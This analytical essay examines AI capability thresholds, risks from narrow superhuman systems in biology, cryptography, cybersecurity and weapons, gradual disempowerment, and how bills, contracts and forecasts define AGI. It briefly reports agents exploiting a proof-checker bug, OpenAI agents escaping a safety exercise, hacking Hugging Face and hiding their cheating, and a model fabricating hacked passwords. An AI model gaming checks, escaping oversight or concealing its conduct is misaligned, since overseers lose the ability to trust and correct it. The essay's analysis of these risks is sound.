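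The evaluation problem threatens the loop more directly, because self-improvement requires a way to tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but could not stop the rest. In AI research, a mistake like this would enter the next generation of models, which might then be better at exploiting such bugs.

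Automated researchers would probably improve AI most in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. AI might therefore improve quickly in a few fields and much more slowly in the rest, and an intelligence explosion could make its abilities more uneven before making it superhuman at everything. This unevenness would not be much protection against a tipping point if AI research were itself one of the fast fields, since automated researchers could then also work on how to check answers in the slower ones.

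## Risks from narrow superhuman systems

An AI that is superhuman in only one field could contribute to a catastrophe, because people can supply the abilities it lacks. For example, criminals could use an AI that can break into a bank's computers even if it can't run a company. Some risks could therefore come well before general superintelligence, or without it. Most of these risks come more from general-purpose models that are extremely good at something dangerous than from specialised programs.

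### Biological weapons

Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes two dangers. Chatbots could help more people make pathogens that experts can already make. Biological design tools, which are narrow systems, could help experts make pathogens worse than any that exist now.

In March 2025 the US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, found that design tools could produce fairly simple molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus. Six months later, researchers reported the 16 working viruses designed with Evo, which made part of that assessment out of date. Those viruses infect only bacteria and have tiny genomes, so they don't show that AI could design a virus dangerous to people. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe,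 examined 57 leading tools and put 13 in its group of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so their developers can't withdraw them.

The best evidence on chatbots comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people who could use AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. People with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot.

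LLMs may have failed to help novices in the trial because laboratory work depends on practical skills that text can't teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation: the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. The need for practical skill remains an obstacle, but the 2025 data don't show how large an obstacle it is on its own.

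The trial also shows that test scores can be a poor measure of danger. By April 2025, AI had matched a team of top virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute study had not expected this until 2030. Yet a few months later, models of about the same generation gave novices in the trial no measurable advantage in completing the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real risk.

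The distinction between design tools and chatbots is also becoming less useful. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) cite OpenAI's November announcement that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without a specialised biology model. Laboratory tests confirmed some of the designs. If general models keep improving at this, one system could both design a molecule and explain to a beginner how to work with it.

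Defences have improved too. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for dangerous sequences, but AI can redesign a harmful protein so that it looks unfamiliar. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to detect such proteins. Two reliably detected even short fragments of redesigned proteins, which exceeds the US guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two. But screening protects people only if DNA companies use it, and Horvitz calls for new methods because the design tools will keep improving.

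Biologists disagree about how bad the worst case is. Sam Rodriques thinks that people greatly overestimate the danger of AI-designed viruses and that the benefits to medicine will be much larger. Kevin Esvelt of MIT replies that a scientist who can't see how to make a civilisation-threatening weapon has not shown that nobody can, especially since careful people who did see a way would keep quiet. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show how likely the risk is, because scientists would also be silent if no such weapon were possible.

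### Cryptography

Banks and websites protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no published method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could, so the US standards agency, NIST, has chosen replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker would have to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The lattices in these standards have a repeating algebraic structure, which makes them efficient, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

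On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that exploits this structure. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, unreleased Claude models had found it. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. For example, if *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice, an attack that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2^256 steps at *n* = 256, while one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps needs 2^64. Doubling *n* raises the first to 2^512 steps but the second only to 2^81, about 131,000 times as many as before.

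These formulas leave out constants, which are enormous in the real attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still completely impractical. The more secure versions of both standards use more parts of the same size, so *n* stays at 256 and the improvement doesn't apply to them directly.

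CIRG concludes that current US standards hold, but it expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken part. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remains confident in its standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster and said cryptographers need to revise their earlier projections because AI is advancing so quickly.

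A separate set of discoveries, about cryptography, is more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had used unreleased models in tests that revealed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other agencies had said that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own systems in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027.

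The hurry makes sense even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed that data is at risk if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the old system, and *z* is the number of years until an attack works. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs three years to switch. The records are safe if an attack is 15 years away, but if AI shortens that to five years, all the records the hospital sends before it switches will become readable while they should still be secret.

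A single mathematical result in cryptography could therefore cross an impact threshold without any general superintelligence. A practical attack on a common cryptographic method would immediately affect every program that uses it, whereas medicines need trials and robots need factories. The risk appears to come from general models with superhuman mathematical ability. The agencies link it to the same models that have solved famous open problems. Their statement calls these models "Super Intelligence", although they fall well short of the usual definition. A specialised mathematical system might have found the same weaknesses, but no such system is known to have done so.

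### Software security

Most computer break-ins exploit mistakes in a particular program, not in the mathematics of cryptography. AI was already good at finding such mistakes in August 2025, when the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $150 on average.

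Attackers can use the same skills. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The attackers needed Claude's broad abilities because a spying operation involves reading documents and deciding what is valuable, as well as finding security flaws.

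Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how good it is at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides use equally good AI, and each side independently finds a share *a* of them. If defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, attackers still have 100 × *a* × (1 − *a*) flaws that only they know about.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only attackers know about |
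|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better AI makes the program less safe at first and much safer later. Real conditions are less favourable to defenders, because repairs take time and many old devices never receive them. But a company can test its program before release, when attackers have no access to it.

Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected leap in finding flaws could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences catch up. The upper rows of the table show this situation, in which both sides improve but defenders have not yet found most of the flaws. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend basing security measures on whether new abilities change the balance between attackers and defenders. That seems more useful than waiting for AGI, since the balance can change while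 a model is still poor at many other things.

Defenders can also prove that a whole class of flaws is absent, an option that attackers lack. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build other software. In some cases it first had to repair bugs. Such proofs used to require a huge amount of human work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

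A proof can cover cases that no amount of testing could. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer would need almost 600 years to test them all at a billion per second. But a proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out memory errors on larger inputs, other kinds of mistake, or an employee giving away a password.

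### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. It needs only a few skills, such as steering and recognising vehicles, and narrow systems can be superhuman at some of them. In a simulated dogfight that DARPA held in 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a program that flew a real drone against three champion pilots and won 15 of 25 races. Robots are still clumsy at handling objects, but that hardly limits a weapon that only has to fly into its target.

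Recognising the right target is harder. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99 percent of military vehicles and 99 percent of civilian ones, and it watches a city with 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It will identify 99 of the military vehicles but also mark 999 civilian ones as military, so about 10 of every 11 vehicles it marks as targets will be civilian. A person who checked each one could prevent most of these mistakes. But militaries have strong reasons to remove that person, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone and one operator can't supervise hundreds of drones.

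Narrow systems are dangerous partly because they lack broader abilities. A program trained to hit tanks detects only tanks, so it would miss things a soldier may notice, such as an enemy trying to surrender or an order that makes no sense. Cheap drones could also let a small group carry out attacks that used to require many willing soldiers. These risks don't depend on AI improving much further.

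On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

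### The Golem Problem

AI can also cause unintended harm. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and carries out orders literally. Morris and colleagues call a system a "Golem Problem" if it is superhuman in one field but lacks the common sense to use its skill safely. They suggest that a model that excels at programming or science but has little awareness of context might pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences. The model that fixed prices in a simulated vending business behaved a little like this, raising profits in ways that could ruin a real company.

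Even simple software can cause this kind of accident if it acts faster than people can react. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The program could send orders very quickly but could not detect that they were absurd. A more capable system could do more damage in the same time, though it might also be more likely to detect the error.

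But Morris and colleagues also argue that a very uneven system may carry less risk of a loss of control than one that is good at everything. The uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a complicated plan by itself, so it continues to depend on people to fill the gaps, and those people have chances to notice a problem and stop it.

Both ideas could be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. A system that can't plan is unlikely to take over a government, but it could still wreck a company's accounts or help a criminal who does the planning. Such weaknesses protect people only until someone works around them. A developer can give a model with poor memory a place to store notes, or connect it to a second model that is good at what the first does badly.

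AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on peaks, such as unusual skill in biology or hacking. Morris and colleagues' third idea is to also monitor the "floor", the level of general ability that a model reaches across the board. They expect a rising floor to make dangerous peaks more likely, because a generally capable model is a better basis for developing special skills. They also argue that complicated attacks usually combine reasoning, programming and knowledge of a field. On this view, a higher and more even floor may be a better warning than any single peak, since it suggests that a model can combine its abilities.

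All three ideas are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call for research into how unevenness relates to real risks. One could compare many models' jaggedness index and lowest scores with records of accidents and misuse, but newer models also have more users and more access to computers, which by itself leads to more incidents. Recent events suggest that the third hypothesis holds for some risks but not others. The spying operation needed a fairly broad model. Finding the weaknesses in cryptography mainly required a peak in mathematical ability, and it happened while the best models still fell short at ordinary office work. Somebody who tracked only the lowest scores would have missed this risk, which is a good argument for also tracking the jaggedness index, as the paper proposes.

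### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attack or accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests.

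This process can happen without a power-seeking AI. Suppose a company lets AI make most of its decisions because this raises profits. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business, and their managers gradually stop understanding the decisions they formally approve. Workers who lose their jobs can no longer threaten to strike. The government begins to get its money from taxing AI companies instead of wages, so it depends more on those companies and less on its citizens. Political scientists describe a similar problem in some countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore the public because they don't need its taxes.

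Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in others. Companies with more money can influence laws and what people read, and changes in law and opinion can then give AI a larger role in the economy. People would still have votes and property, but these would matter less and less. Because each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, people may never agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a possible existential catastrophe, since people might permanently lose the ability to change course.

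One criticism is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If everybody had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them about the process and help them organise against it. But knowing about a problem is not always enough to solve it. A company whose AI warns it that competition is making everyone worse off still can't withdraw from it on its own. Governments do sometimes solve such problems, however, for example by banning child labour, and good advice would make this easier. The argument is strongest if people lose their bargaining power before they understand what is happening.

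Another criticism is that somebody would still own the AI. If a few owners or officials told it what to do, most people would lose influence, but humanity as a whole would not. This is also a serious danger, but it is closer to dictatorship and calls for different remedies, such as limits on who may control the strongest systems.

Critics also doubt that institutions will stop needing people. Commenting on Anthropic's data about its own research, Narayanan predicts that even after AI can do every well-defined task in most office jobs, people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He thinks this bottleneck helps people stay in control if they keep enough opportunities for oversight, but that it might no longer do so if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop. The history of farming partly supports his view. Machines took over nearly all farm work in rich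 countries without making voters powerless, because people found other work that needed doing. This precedent would be much less reassuring if AI could do that other work too.

Gradual disempowerment therefore depends on generality. If a narrow system replaced every radiologist, radiologists would lose their influence, but hospitals would still need nurses and the state would still need taxpayers. Disempowerment might also be less gradual than the term implies. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that AI with very uneven abilities will mostly complement workers, who remain valuable where the AI is weak. AI with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people at the same quality, and then replace them quickly and on a large scale. If so, a long period in which people and AI work well together would not be good evidence that people will keep their bargaining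 power.

### Noah Smith on the intelligence explosion

Many of these dangers receive less attention than the possibility of AI that improves itself. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

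Experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He reasons that in both fields AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. Smith and Naam consider engineered pathogens the most pressing danger, and we can take that danger seriously without settling the debate about an explosion. They argue that engineers can repair software until it is very hard to attack, but nobody understands the human body well enough to protect it the same way. Part of the defence therefore has to be preventing people from making such weapons.

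The other risks don't require an explosion either, though they come from different kinds of AI.

| Risk | Main source | Could narrow systems alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts design worse pathogens | biological design tools, and increasingly general models | yes |
| Novices get help with laboratory work | general-purpose chatbots | unlikely, because novices need many kinds of help |
| Attacks on cryptography | general models with superhuman mathematical ability | perhaps, since one discovery can be enough |
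| Attacks on software | general models that can carry out many steps | partly, by finding flaws for human hackers |
| Autonomous weapons | narrow systems | yes |
| Golem accidents | any uneven system that acts without supervision | yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | general models | only if together they did most of people's work |

Of these risks, only those from autonomous weapons and biological design clearly depend on narrow systems today, and general models are starting to be used for biological design too. A policy of building only narrow AI therefore looks safer than the present path because it would remove or weaken several of these risks, but some of the worst would remain.

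Smith's doubts are a good corrective to the view that AI is safe until it starts to improve itself. However, an intelligence explosion would make most of these risks worse by leaving less time to prepare. Smith and Naam say that what matters is what AI will be able to do by the time a good biological defence is in place, not what it can do today. If building that defence takes five years and AI progress doubles in speed, the defence will have to withstand AI that would otherwise have been ten years away. Slowing AI progress would help, but it would not affect the design tools that people have already downloaded.

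## How laws, contracts and forecasts draw the line

Laws and contracts need a threshold that everyone understands the same way, because a prosecutor has to show that somebody crossed it and a company has to know when payments end. Attempts to write one down are therefore a fair test of whether anybody can state it clearly.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Their September 3 summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Matching people is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill they introduced on September 23 used a stricter definition, under which a system has to beat human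 performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

This threshold is still far below Bostrom's standard of greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. A system slightly better than people in 11 domains out of 20, and incompetent in the other nine, would be illegal. If four of the 11 were branches of mathematics and a court counted them as one domain, the system would lead in only 8 of 17 and become legal. The result also depends on whether "human" means a typical adult or the best expert.

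The bill's second definition, which doesn't count domains, covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). This definition describes what the sponsors fear, but nobody could safely run a full test for that capability.

The bill therefore also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and mentions another, bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its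 own functions as three more.

Reason objects that these traits describe AI that people already use. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Those agents seem to have at least two of the traits, and a poker program that bluffs might too if the traits are read literally.

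I find this objection convincing as a criticism of the bill's wording, but less damaging to the sponsors' aim, since they also want to pause today's most advanced AI. It still matters whether an existing model falls under the pause or the ban, because the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, while the ban is meant to be permanent. The bill also forbids possessing or funding a banned system, and its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a hospital that had downloaded a capable open model would want to know whether the ban covered it.

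In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes the ban as too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They would have to give an independent authority strong evidence that people could control anything with "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy".

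Aguirre's line is easier to state because it uses existing models as its baseline. A developer who wants to cross it has to prove that doing so is safe. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the three properties, and lawmakers would have to specify what date "current" refers to, or the line would rise with every new release.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In November Casar made a narrower proposal, posting "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Casar later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI might attract Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term once without defining it.

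To enforce a law aimed at the feedback threshold, regulators would need to measure only ability at AI research, without weighing it against ability in other fields. But the feedback comes in degrees. A ban that counted any help from AI would cover every company whose programmers use a coding model. If the ban covered only a self-sustaining loop, regulators could not recognise a violation until AI was doing nearly all the work. A law could instead require a named person to approve each training run and each change to the training method. Inspectors could check the records for these approvals, though they could not easily tell whether the person had understood what they were approving.

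### Computing power as a substitute

Because ability is hard to define, lawmakers often count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act (2024) does this, but it also defines a "general-purpose" model in words, as one that "displays significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A large model that can only forecast the weather does not count. This is one of the few cases where a regulator has had to separate narrow from general systems in practice, and the distinction still relies on judgment about what a model can do.

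The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the company can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Crossing the threshold only brings more scrutiny, and Europeans can still use the model. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their pause, but with much harsher consequences. A 2025 Senate bill set its threshold for "advanced" AI ten times higher, at 10^26, and according to Congress Docket, it would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

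A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line. With twice as much text, it needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the line. Anyone can do this calculation before training starts, but can test the model's ability only after training has begun.

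The disadvantage is that the relation between computing and ability keeps changing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a pause at 10^25 would cover a 2023 model that scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale for AGI. If software efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 will take only about 1.2 × 10^23 in 2028. A model with a dangerous ability could then fall below a threshold that it would once have exceeded. Most biological design tools already need far less computing than the threshold.

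### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the charter's definition of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits, but a narrow system that sold advertisements very well might pass this test, and a superintelligence that its owner gave away might fail it.

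OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. Willison (2026) traces what happened next through the companies' own statements. In October 2025 they agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

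Two months later, the two companies replaced much of this with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030. The total payments are capped and no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*.

The panel settled who would decide whether the threshold had been reached, but left the threshold itself undefined. I take the outcome as fairly good evidence that the line was unworkable, because two companies with excellent lawyers and a lot of money at stake eventually chose fixed dates instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, since OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, and Microsoft may have given up the clause as part of a larger bargain.

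Greg Brockman therefore did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" on September 3, 2026. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban the same day. Its definition included systems that merely match people, so the ban would criminalize roughly what Brockman was claiming OpenAI had achieved.

### Separate lines inside the laboratories

AI companies' safety policies mostly don't set a threshold for general intelligence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It is "High" in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year also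 has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons and for AI research. One of the research thresholds is a doubling of research speed, which Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed.

One reason to set separate thresholds is that different dangers need different safeguards, and no one could tell from a general intelligence score which ones to use. To stop novices from making pathogens, a company filters the model's answers and checks who is asking. Those measures don't address the risks of a model that speeds up AI research inside the company, where the main needs are to prevent theft and monitor the model's work.

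Uneven progress across domains is another reason to set separate thresholds. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, but didn't do so in cybersecurity until February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. A single threshold would have come too late for biology or too early for cybersecurity.

These lines are blurred too. OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. In Active Site's trial that same summer, novices with AI did no better at completing the core laboratory tasks than those without. A company often acts when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the line, which may be well before the model has done so. This caution seems right when a mistake could cause a pandemic, but it means the date a model is said to cross the line depends partly on how good the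 tests are.

The larger weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the policy. Some risks also have no threshold that a single model could cross. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would come from many institutions' decisions to rely on AI.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Forecasts of "human-level" AI currently range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because their wording differs. Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind and co-creator of the Legg-Hutter score, forecasts "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. Digg reported his latest estimate in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its figures the same month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters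 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). "Superforecasters" are people with excellent records at prediction.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
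| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | the same | median 2047, if it happens this century |

Forecasters can give different probabilities without disagreeing if they are predicting different milestones. If reaching a harder milestone means that AI has also reached an easier one, the harder one can't be more likely by a given date. Any system that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do what people typically do, or very nearly. One person could therefore hold both Legg's 65 percent for the easier milestone and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent for the harder one, so the two forecasts are no evidence of disagreement.

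The same rule shows that the AI Futures Project and the panel do disagree. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in nearly every office occupation. The project must therefore put the chance of something very close to the panel's milestone arriving before 2028 at no less than about 35 to 65 percent, while the panel's medians fall some twenty years later.

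The word "every" explains some of the gap. If AI had an independent 99 percent chance of surpassing the 90th-percentile professionals in each of 200 occupations by a certain year, it would almost certainly surpass them in at least 190, but the chance of surpassing them in all 200 would be only 13 percent. Real occupations are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a milestone that requires every occupation is still reached only when AI surpasses professionals in the last one. For this to account for two decades, AI would have to fall short in a few occupations for all that time while already being better than top experts at nearly everything else, including AI research. I think it is much more likely that most of the panel doubted AI would be that good soon.

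The panel's condition widens the gap. An expert might see an 80 percent chance that the milestone comes this century and give 2050 as the median date, assuming it does. That implies only a 40 percent chance that it comes by 2050, so the expert's unconditional median is later.

The difference between the panel and the AI Futures Project is probably due in part to timing. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was the project's main reason for moving its dates. Some of the experts might now answer differently. The disagreement about whether faster AI research leads quickly to ability in other fields would remain, and no choice of definition can settle it.

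### Toner's proposal

Helen Toner, who thinks people should stop using AGI as a milestone, shows that definitions vary even within one company. Google DeepMind has defined AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires all human cognitive capabilities.

She argues that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the milestone that would bring the change and explain why. Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause job losses from which workers never recover. Self-sufficient AI, which would get its energy and chips without human help, could do without people altogether. AI that deserved moral consideration would change how people ought to treat it.

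This is good advice, mainly because each milestone comes with a mechanism that people can dispute. Someone can accept that AI will automate its own research and deny that an intelligence explosion would follow, but two people arguing about whether AGI will transform the economy may mean different machines by "AGI". Naming a milestone doesn't make it precise, however. "Automate" is as ambiguous in Toner's first example as it is in the Sanders bill, and automating 90 percent of AI research has very different effects from automating all of it.

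Toner would keep "superintelligence" for now as a rough term for AI far beyond today's, but that may not work for long either. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a separate British bill to prevent superintelligence, though such bills from individual members of parliament very rarely become law. If politicians use the word both for a product they want to develop before their rivals and for a danger they want to outlaw, it will soon be as vague as AGI.

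### What an outsider could check

The lines differ a great deal in who could tell that AI had crossed them, and when.

| Line | Who could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 training operations | a regulator with the company's records | before training ends |
| Meaningful help for novices in biology | independent researchers with a laboratory and volunteers | months after they get the model |
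| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | outside testers, for a sample of occupations | after long trials on real work |
| AI has doubled the pace of AI research | evaluators with access to the company's data | after many months of faster progress |
| Self-improvement that sustains itself | the company, and perhaps evaluators inside it | once AI does nearly all the research |
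| Able to disempower humanity | nobody, with confidence | possibly only when it happens |

Computing power is the easiest measure to check but the weakest guide to what a model can do. The lines towards the bottom matter most and become visible latest. OpenAI tries to deal with this in its framework by using two alternative signs for its highest self-improvement threshold. One is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, which testers might detect early. The other is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, which is much harder to dispute but would come after much of the change had happened.

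METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its assessment still appeared about 13 months after the acceleration had begun. A law that took effect only after this kind of evidence appeared would have let AI research run at twice its former speed for a year.
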